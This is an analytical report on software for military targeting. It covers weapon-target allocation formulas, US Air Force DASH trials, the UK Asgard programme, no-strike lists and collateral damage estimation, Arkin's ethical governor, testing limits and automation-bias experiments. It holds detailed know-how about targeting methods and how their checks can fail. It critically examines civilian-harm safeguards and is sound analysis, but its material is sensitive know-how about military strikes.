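The same two weapons left 5.8 when the force fired them together. The gain comes entirely from assessing the damage between shots, so it depends on that assessment being accurate. If observers reported every shot at A as a hit, weapon 1 would always go to B and the total would return to 5.8. If they reported every shot as a miss, both weapons would go to A and the total would be 6.8, worse than if nobody had looked. A mobile launcher may also leave before anyone has confirmed the damage.

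### Choosing what the formula counts

Ahuja and colleagues tested their programs on random target values between 25 and 100 and random success probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, because real data are classified. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but a force using one has to supply its own values because the software cannot calculate them.

Planners also have to choose what to value, and Hosein and Athans show that this choice can change the whole strategy of a defence. For example, two towns of equal value might each face two incoming missiles. The defender has four interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of stopping a missile, and any missile that gets through destroys its town. To stop as many missiles as possible, the defender should fire one interceptor at each missile, which stops two on average. Each town survives only if the interceptors stop both of its missiles,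 a one-in-four chance, so on average half a town survives.

If the aim is instead to save as much of the towns' value as possible, the defender should fire all four interceptors at the missiles heading for one town. That town then survives with probability 0.75 × 0.75, about 56 per cent, and the other is certain to be lost. More towns survive on average, though the defender stops fewer missiles. Hosein and Athans call this a preferential defence. Whoever chooses the objective also decides whether a government may leave one town unprotected for a slightly better average, which is a political and moral question.

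Weapon costs raise a similar choice. Mammadov and colleagues add the cost of the weapons to the value of the surviving targets, so planners must express the price of a missile and the importance of a radar in the same unit. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) treats the two as separate objectives. The software then produces a set of plans that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, and a person chooses among them. This takes more of the user's time but lets them see the trade-off.

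Mammadov and colleagues also write that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage". Their own objective includes the surviving value of the targets and the cost of the weapons, but has no term for civilian harm. Using fewer weapons may harm fewer people, but their algorithm would rate a strike on a crowded street the same as one on an empty field if the target values, probabilities and costs were equal.

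### Penalties and prohibitions

Planners can make the software account for the people on B's street by adding a penalty to the total of any plan that strikes B. With a penalty *h*, sending weapon 1 at B and weapon 2 at A scores 5.8 + *h*, while sending both at A still scores 6.8. The best plan strikes B if *h* is below 1.0 and sends both weapons at A if *h* is above 1.0.

A penalty of 0.9 and one of 1.1 therefore lead to opposite results for the people on the street. Whoever set the penalty, not the optimiser, decided how much weight to give civilian harm, perhaps months earlier and without this street in mind. A collateral damage estimate would give the size of the harm, but somebody still has to convert it into units of target value.

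The effect of a penalty also depends on the other numbers. Suppose that *h* is 2, so the software does not recommend striking B, and that the force then receives a third weapon identical to weapon 1. The best plan is now to send one strong weapon and weapon 2 against A and the other strong weapon against B, for a score of 2.6 + 2 = 4.6. Sending all three against A gives a worse score of 6.16. The weight given to civilian harm is the same, but the software now recommends striking B because the extra weapon would add little against A. The penalty would have to exceed 3.56 to prevent the strike on B.

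Under a hard prohibition, planners exclude every plan that strikes B, and the software chooses from the rest. In the original example, this leaves 6.8 in target value instead of 5.8. The prohibition holds however many weapons arrive and however much B is worth. With a penalty of 2, raising B's value from 6 to 8 is enough for the software to recommend the strike again, so an officer who wants to hit B could get that recommendation by adjusting the value.

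Prohibitions suit rules that allow no trade-offs, such as the ban on attacking civilians or an entry on a no-strike list. They suit proportionality less well, because that rule permits some expected harm. Planners could set a cap on expected casualties, but a cap of five would not make the software rank a plan expected to kill one person above a plan expected to kill four. The rule on precautions gives a commander a reason to choose the less harmful plan. Adding a penalty for expected casualties below the cap would help, but the formula still adds up gains and losses over the whole plan, whereas the law requires a judgement about each attack.

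Strict constraints can also leave no permissible plan. If headquarters requires a 90 per cent chance of destroying B but forbids the only weapon that could achieve it, the program will report no solution. Somebody must then decide which requirement to relax, and under time pressure they may choose the one that protects civilians.

### Wrong inputs

An exact method guarantees the best plan only for the numbers it receives. If weapon 1's real chance against B is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the plan it recommends leaves 7.0, which is worse than the greedy result of 6.8. The greedy plan is better whenever that probability is below about 0.53. It is also better if the probability is 0.7 but B is worth less than about 4.6. Officers who disagree slightly about the importance of a command post could therefore receive different plans from the same program, each correct for its inputs. Running the calculation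 with several plausible sets of numbers would reveal this sensitivity, which officers can't see from a single recommended plan.

The multiplication in the formula also assumes that weapons succeed or fail independently. The chance that A survives both weapons is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the coordinates are wrong, and wrong coordinates make both weapons miss, the chance of survival becomes

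0.1 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.172

which is more than twice as high. A third weapon aimed at the same coordinates would not correct the mistake.

The worst errors are in identifying targets. When staff enter a school as a military building, as happened at Minab, the school has a positive target value and no prohibition on striking it. A better algorithm would then assign the weapons most certain to destroy it. The standard formula does not test whether an entry belongs on the target list.

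### Trials against human staffs

In 2025 the US Air Force held three rounds of DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series that compares software with human planners. The Air Force claimed that in the first round software made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than human planners made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

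DASH 2, held in Las Vegas that summer, came closest to weapon–target assignment. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the task as "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do the work unaided, then had two weeks to build tools. The final demonstrations compared crews working with and without the software.

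Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds. The human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Each course of action was a proposed combination of aircraft, weapons and targets for carrying out a mission. Breaking Defense calculated that the software generated options about 400 times faster.

Claude added that some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. In the formula, the success probability was wrong because it did not depend on the weather. Such a plan looks sensible to anyone who does not know both the weapon and the forecast, and Claude expected that humans would have to keep checking whether plans were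 viable. He blamed the errors on the short development time and thought later versions would do better.

The Department of War nevertheless described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. The two accounts are compatible if the human crews also made mistakes, but the department gives no error rate for them. It does say that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. It also reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The number of options is a poor measure of usefulness without a reliable way to narrow them down. If 70 per cent were valid, each set of 300 would contain about 90 invalid solutions, and an officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to review the set.

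In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on broader problems, including long-range strikes, moving aircraft to other bases and protecting a disabled ship. In an official Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) reports that the people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

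The gap is large, but the comparison favoured the software in several ways. The 97 per cent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure describes human performance in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The people and the software both received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the people forgot or misremembered parts. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that its software could process them. The documents also supplied each weapon's probability of success, which a staff at war would have to estimate.

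Henley does not give the criteria for "viable and tactically valid", so an outsider cannot tell whether the 52 per cent of human options that failed would have lost aircraft or merely broken a planning rule. He also does not say how many plans the percentages are based on. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and the team that led the trials was also developing the command system that such tools are meant to join. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The high score is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2.

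The trials do support the narrower conclusion that, given prepared data and a defined problem, software can draft many plans much faster than a staff, and a good tool can make fewer errors than people who are new to the problem. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

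### Asgard

Britain is trying to shorten the same stage for its army. The Ministry of Defence announced the Asgard programme in October 2024 and says the programme has more than £1 billion in funding. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies to work on it under four-year contracts, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). They include the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing, older defence suppliers such as QinetiQ and Leonardo, and general technology and consulting companies.

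The ministry divides finding and striking a target into "sense", "decide" and "effect". The contracts cover "decide", through software that helps land forces make decisions. The work extends well beyond weapon–target assignment and includes combining data, building applications, and providing storage and computing power near the front. Computer Weekly calls the products autonomous targeting systems, but the contract documents describe decision support.

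Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, argues that faster targeting decisions erode human oversight and will inevitably cause more civilian casualties. More casualties are not inevitable, because a staff that receives a weapon recommendation in eight seconds could spend the other 16 minutes checking the target or waiting for a street to empty. But Asgard is meant to help fulfil the ambitions of the government's 2025 defence review, which promised a tenfold increase in lethality over ten years. If officials judge the programme mainly by that figure, commanders will have more reason to use the saved time for another strike. Computer Weekly asked the ministry what it was doing to prevent greater civilian casualties and received no reply.

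## Automated checks before a strike

A weapon-assignment program treats every entry on the target list as a target, so people or software have to check separately whether an entry belongs there and whether a strike would be lawful. Armed forces use lists of protected places and estimates of civilian harm for these checks. Roboticists have also proposed software that could stop a weapon from firing.

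### No-strike lists

A no-strike list records places a force must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out how US commands built and used these lists. A classified edition has since replaced it, so current practice may differ.

Staff queried a national database, in which every facility had a code for its function, and used the codes for protected facilities to produce a first version of the no-strike list. The Defense Intelligence Agency looked for wrong coordinates, duplicate entries and wrong codes. The command compared the no-strike list with the target list whenever either changed, and had to check each target against the latest no-strike list before attacking. If an aid agency reported a clinic that nobody had verified, the command could add it to the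 no-strike list at once and confirm the details later.

Software can make these comparisons quickly, but it finds only conflicts between records. A school coded as a military base, as the school in Minab was, would not appear in the query, and comparing the lists would not flag it.

The 2015 rules contained some protection against such errors. Staff had to record a protected building on a military site as a separate facility and assume its use was civilian unless they confirmed otherwise. Images used to estimate civilian harm generally could not be more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but according to a footnote, this limit did not require anyone to update the database. A recent image of Minab would have shown signs of a school, but an analyst would still have had to notice them and question the label.

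A place can also lose its protection, for example if the enemy stores weapons in a school. The regional commander or a designated representative had to take such a place off the list and record the reason. A force did not have to wait for this if it was taking fire from the place, or if it had confirmed intelligence that the place was in military use and urgently needed to strike. These exceptions are understandable, but they apply when staff have the least time to find a mistake.

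### Collateral damage estimation

Under the 2015 method, the analyst who estimates civilian harm confirms that someone else has identified the target but is not responsible for repeating the identification. According to the document describing that method, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, so an analyst can do the estimate correctly and still miss the most common cause of collateral damage.

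The basic calculation compares two distances. One is the distance from the target to the nearest civilian object. The other is the collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of the warhead with the likely error in where it lands. That error has two parts, which the method combines as

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Each term is the radius of a circle that should contain the true point 90 per cent of the time. If a missile's delivery error is 6 metres and the error in locating the target is 8 metres, the total error is 10 metres. If no civilian object lies within the collateral effects radius, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise it is "high" and the analyst goes to the next level.

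| Level | Analysis | Condition on the strike if the result is low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses one radius large enough for almost any non-nuclear US weapon | None |
| 2 | Considers precision-guided weapons as a group | A precision-guided weapon |
| 3 | Uses the radius of a particular weapon and method of delivery | That weapon and method |
| 4 | Considers how nearby buildings are built, and normally assumes that the warhead explodes underground or inside the target | That warhead and a delayed fuse |
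| 5 | Estimates the number of civilian casualties | Depends on the casualty limit in force |

"Low" still allows for some injuries. At the first three levels, an unprotected person standing outside the radius has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and instead limits damage to buildings.

Suppose the nearest house is 70 metres from the launcher beside the market road. If the chosen missile has a radius of 90 metres at level 3 and 40 metres at level 4, the estimate is high at level 3 and low at level 4. The method leaves out pedestrians and passing cars because analysts cannot predict where they will be, but it requires analysts to count gatherings they can predict. An analyst who knows it is market day should therefore go on to level 5, while one who doesn't know could stop at level 4 with a low estimate. The method also omits secondary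 explosions, which matter for a vehicle carrying a fuelled missile.

At level 5, analysts use tables of how many people usually occupy each kind of building by day and by night. The 2015 method compared the resulting estimate with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" set in the orders for the operation. If the estimate was higher, the target was "sensitive" and the decision passed to a higher authority unless orders had delegated it. Software can do the multiplication, but the result depends on the assumed number of occupants. With a cut-off of five, an estimate of six would send the decision to the higher authority. If the analyst assumed half as many people in each building, the estimate would be three and the decision would stay at the original level.

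The cut-off determined only who could approve a strike, not whether the harm would be excessive. The trade publication Defense Daily reported that the classified edition removed cut-off values. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that such a number forces commanders to discuss what level of civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon replied that its estimation process is rigorous and regularly updated with data from weapons and strikes. Both points can be right, because a commander can have a more accurate estimate and still not know when to ask a superior.

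Updating the method requires someone to count the civilians whom strikes actually harm. Defense Daily reported an argument that the Pentagon should recalibrate the model if it systematically predicts too many or too few casualties. Correcting an overestimate would give commanders more freedom, and correcting an underestimate would protect civilians. The Intercept (2025) reported in April that officials expected staff who work on civilian harm to move to other roles. Central Command replied that its team would keep supporting mitigation and assessment "for the foreseeable future". Officials later said that one of ten people remained there, which leaves little capacity to compare predictions with results.

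These estimates inform a commander's decision but do not stop a weapon. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), calls its method a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. The US instruction similarly says the method should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target.

### The ethical governor

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor," software that could block the weapon itself. It sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. Arkin named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

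The robot is meant to have "lethal autonomy", which Arkin defines as the ability to attack a selected target without a human starting or confirming the attack. He adds that a human remains in the loop at the highest level by giving the robot its mission, though that person is not in the loop under the usual definition.

The governor has two sets of rules. Prohibitions come from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Obligations come from the orders for the mission, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. It allows an attack to proceed only if

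D and not (F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

D is true if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is true if its prohibition applies, and each O is true if its obligation applies. The robot holds fire by default, since it can attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

If the attack passes this test, another part of the program searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm while still destroying the target. It then compares the remaining harm with a table that limits collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, graded from 1 to 5. Grade 1 allows no collateral damage, grade 2 allows low damage, grades 3 and 4 medium, and grade 5 high. Arkin's team invented these values to demonstrate the design.

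The team tested a prototype in simulation. In one scenario, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that would spare both buildings but could kill whoever was in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

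The cemetery case shows how programmers interpret a law when they encode it. The legal text in the prototype prohibits attacks on cultural property. The coded rule prohibits attacks on a target near such property, so someone had to decide what counts as near. The rule protected the funeral only because of its location. Some other rule, or the estimate of civilian harm, would have had to protect a procession on an ordinary road.

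To assess the launcher beside the market road, the governor would need several inputs.

| Part of the test | What the governor needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A certainty that the truck is a launcher, and a minimum to compare it with | Recognition software, and a person who sets the minimum |
| Prohibitions | Whether the truck is in the permitted area, near a protected place or already out of action | Sensors, maps and databases |
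| Obligation | An order that covers mobile launchers | Officers who wrote the orders |
| Harm to civilians | Who is on the road and what each weapon would do to them | Sensors and weapons data |
| Proportionality | A grade of military necessity, and the harm that each grade allows | People who assign the grade and write the table |

Suppose the recognition software is 84 per cent certain, the minimum is 80 per cent, no prohibition applies, and the orders require attacks on launchers. The lowest achievable harm to the villagers is "medium". The governor allows the strike if someone has given the launcher grade 4, but blocks it at grade 2. No sensor can measure that grade, because it depends on how likely the launcher is to fire, what an attack on the airbase would cost, and whether the force could protect the base in another way. At grade 5 the table permits any level of harm, so it cannot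 identify excessive harm.

The governor also depends on facts that may not be available. Cameras may show four people beside the truck without revealing whether they are its crew or villagers asking the driver to move. If the truck is actually a crane and the recognition software misidentifies it with high confidence, the governor will apply its rules correctly to false information. Arkin's team described accurate identification, with a measure of its uncertainty, as a major assumption of the research.

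One clear advantage of the design over an approval given ten minutes earlier is that the program recomputes its evidence every time the robot proposes an attack. If a bus stops beside the truck, the governor can hold fire, provided the sensors detect the bus and the weapon has not already left the aircraft.

Arkin responds to doubts about whether robots can identify legitimate targets by saying that people also find this hard in the fog of war, and that future robots may do better. Lecture slides from Tufts University quote him as saying that he does not expect an unmanned system to be perfectly ethical in battle. Comparison with soldiers is a reasonable standard, because a machine that makes fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers in the same situation would save lives even if it sometimes failed. But the prototype's scenarios did not compare it with people, and they gave it the target identifications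 that Arkin's critics doubt a machine can make. A fair trial would also include people who receive the governor's warnings and make the decision themselves.

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he received little or no feedback after handing in the project and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would use the design.

### When a second check helps

The governor could use outside intelligence as well as its own sensors. This helps most if the intelligence's errors are independent of the sensors'. In the earlier example, 495 of a detector's 585 flags were wrong, and an independent second check raised the share of correct flags from 15 per cent to about 75 per cent.

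Before the detector runs, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector raises them to 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. The check passes 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other vehicles, so if its errors are independent of the detector's, it multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18, and raises them to 36 to 11.

This multiplication works only if the check errs as often on vehicles the detector got wrong as on other vehicles. Suppose that 198 of the 495 wrong flags come from an outdated record that both the detector and the check use. All 198 pass, along with about 15 of the other 297. That leaves 81 of the 90 launchers and 213 other vehicles, so only about 28 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. If the check only rereads the same record, all 585 vehicles pass and the share stays at 15 per cent. Staff would then see two confirmations for every vehicle and might trust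 the list more, although it had not improved.

The no-strike check can fail in this way because its list comes from the same kind of database as the target entries. Two recognition programs trained on the same images may also share mistakes, even if different companies built the programs. Shared mistakes are less likely between a radar image and a photograph, or between a new photograph and an old record. But neither a radar image nor a new photograph helps if both show a decoy that reproduces the launcher's shape and metal.

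Testers can measure how independent two checks are by counting the ordinary vehicles that both wrongly flag. If each check wrongly flags 5 per cent of ordinary vehicles and their errors are independent, about 0.25 per cent should be flagged by both, or 25 of the 9,900 in the example. If both flag the same 200, they share a cause of error that testers need to find. Testers should measure a human reviewer's independence in the same way, because an officer who reads only the software's evidence may repeat its mistake.

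Even an independent check has a cost. In the example it rejects nine real launchers that the detector had found.

### What testing can show

Suppose that a buyer wants evidence that a program mistakes an ordinary truck for a launcher less than once in 1,000 times. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a perfect record no more than 5 per cent of the time:

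0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 2,995, so the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The required number is approximately 3/*p*, so supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the program fails once, the tester needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the original claim.

The trials must be independent. A video with 3,000 frames of one truck is closer to one trial than to 3,000, because whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

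The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If 2,900 of the trials took place in clear weather and 100 in dust, the perfect record supports only the claim that the failure rate in dust is below about 3 per cent, a limit 30 times higher than the overall one. An enemy who learns this can wait for dust or create smoke. More trials at the old camera angle would not have revealed why the Air Force program failed at a new one.

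Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about ten wrong identifications among the 9,900 ordinary vehicles in the earlier example.

Testers can check whether the governor applies its table correctly, but they can't check whether the table is right, because proportionality has no agreed set of correct answers.

### Legal reviews and run-time monitors

Lawyers depend on this evidence when they review a new weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 prescribes no method and does not require states to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely judge how thorough a review was.

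For an ordinary bomb, reviewers can examine its effects and accuracy and leave the choice of target to the commander. If the weapon chooses its own target, they also need to know how often, and in what settings, it will mistake a civilian object for a military one. A missile that recognises launchers might be approved for use in an empty desert but not on a road with similar trucks, and a useful approval would state those limits. Article 36 may not cover software that only recommends targets, because the software may not count as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare". A state can review it anyway, and the Minab strike gives a practical reason to do so.

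A weapon approved before use may still operate outside the conditions that reviewers considered. A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks for this during operation. It might compare the weapon's position with a permitted area, the time with a deadline, or the camera angle with the range covered in testing. If a value falls outside its limits, the monitor can block the attack or return control to a person. A simple monitor may contain only a few rules, which makes it easier to test thoroughly than an elaborate one such as the ethical governor.

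A monitor that checked the camera angle could have warned users of the Air Force program before they trusted its answer. But designers can monitor only the conditions they thought to measure. A monitor may also share a fault with the system it supervises. If an enemy falsifies the satellite navigation signal, a weapon may fly to the wrong place while its boundary check reports that it is inside the permitted area. Holding fire is also not always safe, because the crew may die if a ship's defence gun stops during a missile attack.

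### Systems that keep learning

Tests and reviews apply to a particular version of a system. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article by the researcher Ayeza Areej, distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed data before use, from continual learning systems, which keep updating during use. Certification shows that a system met certain requirements under stated conditions at one time. If the system later changes in response to events in combat, its certification no longer describes the version in use.

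Suppose version 1 passes 3,000 trials without a failure, which suggests a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and then updates itself. Testers can run both versions on 3,000 new cases and count how often their answers differ, without knowing the correct answers. If the answers never differ, the two versions probably disagree in fewer than 1 case in 1,000. Adding the two limits puts the new version's failure rate below 2 in 1,000, with somewhat less than 95 per cent confidence. Each further update checked this way weakens the guarantee, until testers have to repeat the full trial. A weapon that updates itself several times during a mission leaves no time for either test.

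Areej adds that an enemy can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to influence what the system learns. For example, an enemy might repeatedly drive launchers marked as civilian lorries. The system could learn to ignore launchers with those markings, or to treat civilian lorries as launchers. Areej recommends limits on where and when adaptive systems may operate, continuous monitoring, and ways to deactivate or reassess them when their behaviour changes.

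Developers can avoid much of the problem by freezing the system during operations. They collect data from the field, train a new version elsewhere, test it, and then release it. The delay means that a new kind of decoy will keep working until the next release. Even a useful repair, such as the one engineers made to Maven's algorithm during an exercise, produces a new version that may make different errors.

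Even a frozen system can change if its supplier controls the updates. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, points out that a commercial provider's update can change the kinds of error a model makes, even when the update is an improvement. It recommends that armed forces keep the right to stay on a chosen version and to return to an earlier one. This would let a force keep using the version it had tested, but the force would still have to test that version again when it moved to a new region or the enemy changed its equipment.

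## What happens when a person must approve a machine's recommendation

Automated checks can miss a mislabelled school, so the last safeguard before a strike is often a person who must approve it. In spring 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "humans make decisions" and AI does not make lethal ones (Lyngaas, 2026). *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) adds that the law makes commanders responsible for such decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI. But witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

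### What a reviewer needs

Human review is useful only if the reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the machine's and act on it. The reviewer therefore needs time, competence, information that does not come from the machine, and the authority to refuse. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) draws a similar list from earlier research: the person must be able to understand the system, monitor it as it works, step in, and answer for the outcome.

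An officer who must approve a strike recommended by software needs enough time, information from outside the software, training, and the freedom to delay without being punished. More of one does little to make up for a lack of another. Suppose the software labels a crane truck beside a market road as a launcher. In ten seconds, the officer can read the label but cannot watch the video. With ten minutes but only the software's picture and score, the officer may notice an obvious mistake but will probably not discover that the picture is a week old. More pictures won't help an officer who has never learned to tell a launcher from a crane. An officer who recognises the crane but expects a reprimand for delaying the attack may approve the strike anyway.

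A useful measure of a review would be how many wrong recommendations and how many right ones the officer refuses. The total number of refusals does not show whether the review works. Suppose that ten of 100 recommendations are wrong and an officer refuses ten at random. On average, the officer will refuse nine right ones and one wrong one, so nine of the remaining 90 will still be wrong, the same 10 per cent as before.

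### Why people find it hard to check machines

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but loses the skill to do so through lack of practice. If the designers chose a computer because it decides faster than a person, no person can check each decision at the same speed. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least experience of failure.

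Her examples came from industrial plants, where operators take over a running process. An officer who approves targets has a narrower job, but the problem of lost skill still applies. Analysts who once searched hours of video for launchers will get out of practice if they now only confirm a program's alerts, and their successors may never learn to search.

Watching for rare events is also tiring. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, which psychologists call a loss of vigilance. The experiment suggests that a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct recommendations is poorly prepared to notice an error in the next one.

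Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on the crane. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. If Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, as officials said after the Minab strike, their failure to check the school's record was an error of omission.

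People with the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the algorithm outperform that forecaster.

A general instruction to trust software less could reduce automation bias but also increase algorithm aversion. Suppose a program is right 95 per cent of the time and an officer working alone is right 80 per cent. Overruling the program at every disagreement would lower accuracy to 80 per cent, while never overruling it would leave accuracy at 95 per cent and make the review redundant. The officer can improve on the program only by recognising which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

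### An experiment in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (preprint 2023, journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. Their experiment involved 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. They answered, then usually received advice from what the survey called either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

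People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the survey described the adviser as fully trained, they changed it most often on the human's advice. When it described the adviser as still in training, they changed it more often on the AI's. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even an unfinished algorithm less prone to error than a human trainee.

Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people's likelihood of changing an answer on the AI's advice varied with how much they knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience in one index. Their statistical model estimated the chance of a change at 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, rising to a peak of 25 per cent and then falling to 16 per cent for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are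 overconfident about it.

The results show who defers to AI, but they are weaker evidence of who defers too much, because changing an answer was sometimes right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, or 53 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had good reason to accept help. Horowitz and Kahn also compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so they could not show that teaching someone about AI would move that person along the curve.

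They justified using the general public partly by saying that relatively junior personnel do this kind of identification. They saw no reason to expect such personnel to perform differently from the public, but a later experiment suggested that they might.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets to take part for a little course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The team compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

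The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds a hidden feature could make the advice impossible to check. The team recorded automation bias when a participant switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, and algorithm aversion when the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
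| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The percentages are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those with correct advice. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after the team adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. These higher figures are the better starting point for an armed force estimating how often its reviewers would accept a bad recommendation.

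The results on right advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were about equally reluctant to accept it. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest that they also counted rounds in which it agreed. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of easier rounds with advice is 1,560 for the public and 524 for the cadets, close to the 1,592 and 516 in the table. If the totals include rounds of agreement, a participant who was right from the start and kept the answer counted as rejecting right advice.

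Since the AI was right in about half the rounds, 45 per cent of all rounds is about 90 per cent of those in which it was right. Participants are unlikely to have distrusted the AI that strongly, but many could easily have had the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The near-identical percentages are therefore poor evidence that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI.

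The same feature of the totals would strengthen the finding on automation bias. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. If the cadets started with the right answer more often, as their practice scores suggest, they had more chances to be misled and still followed wrong advice less often.

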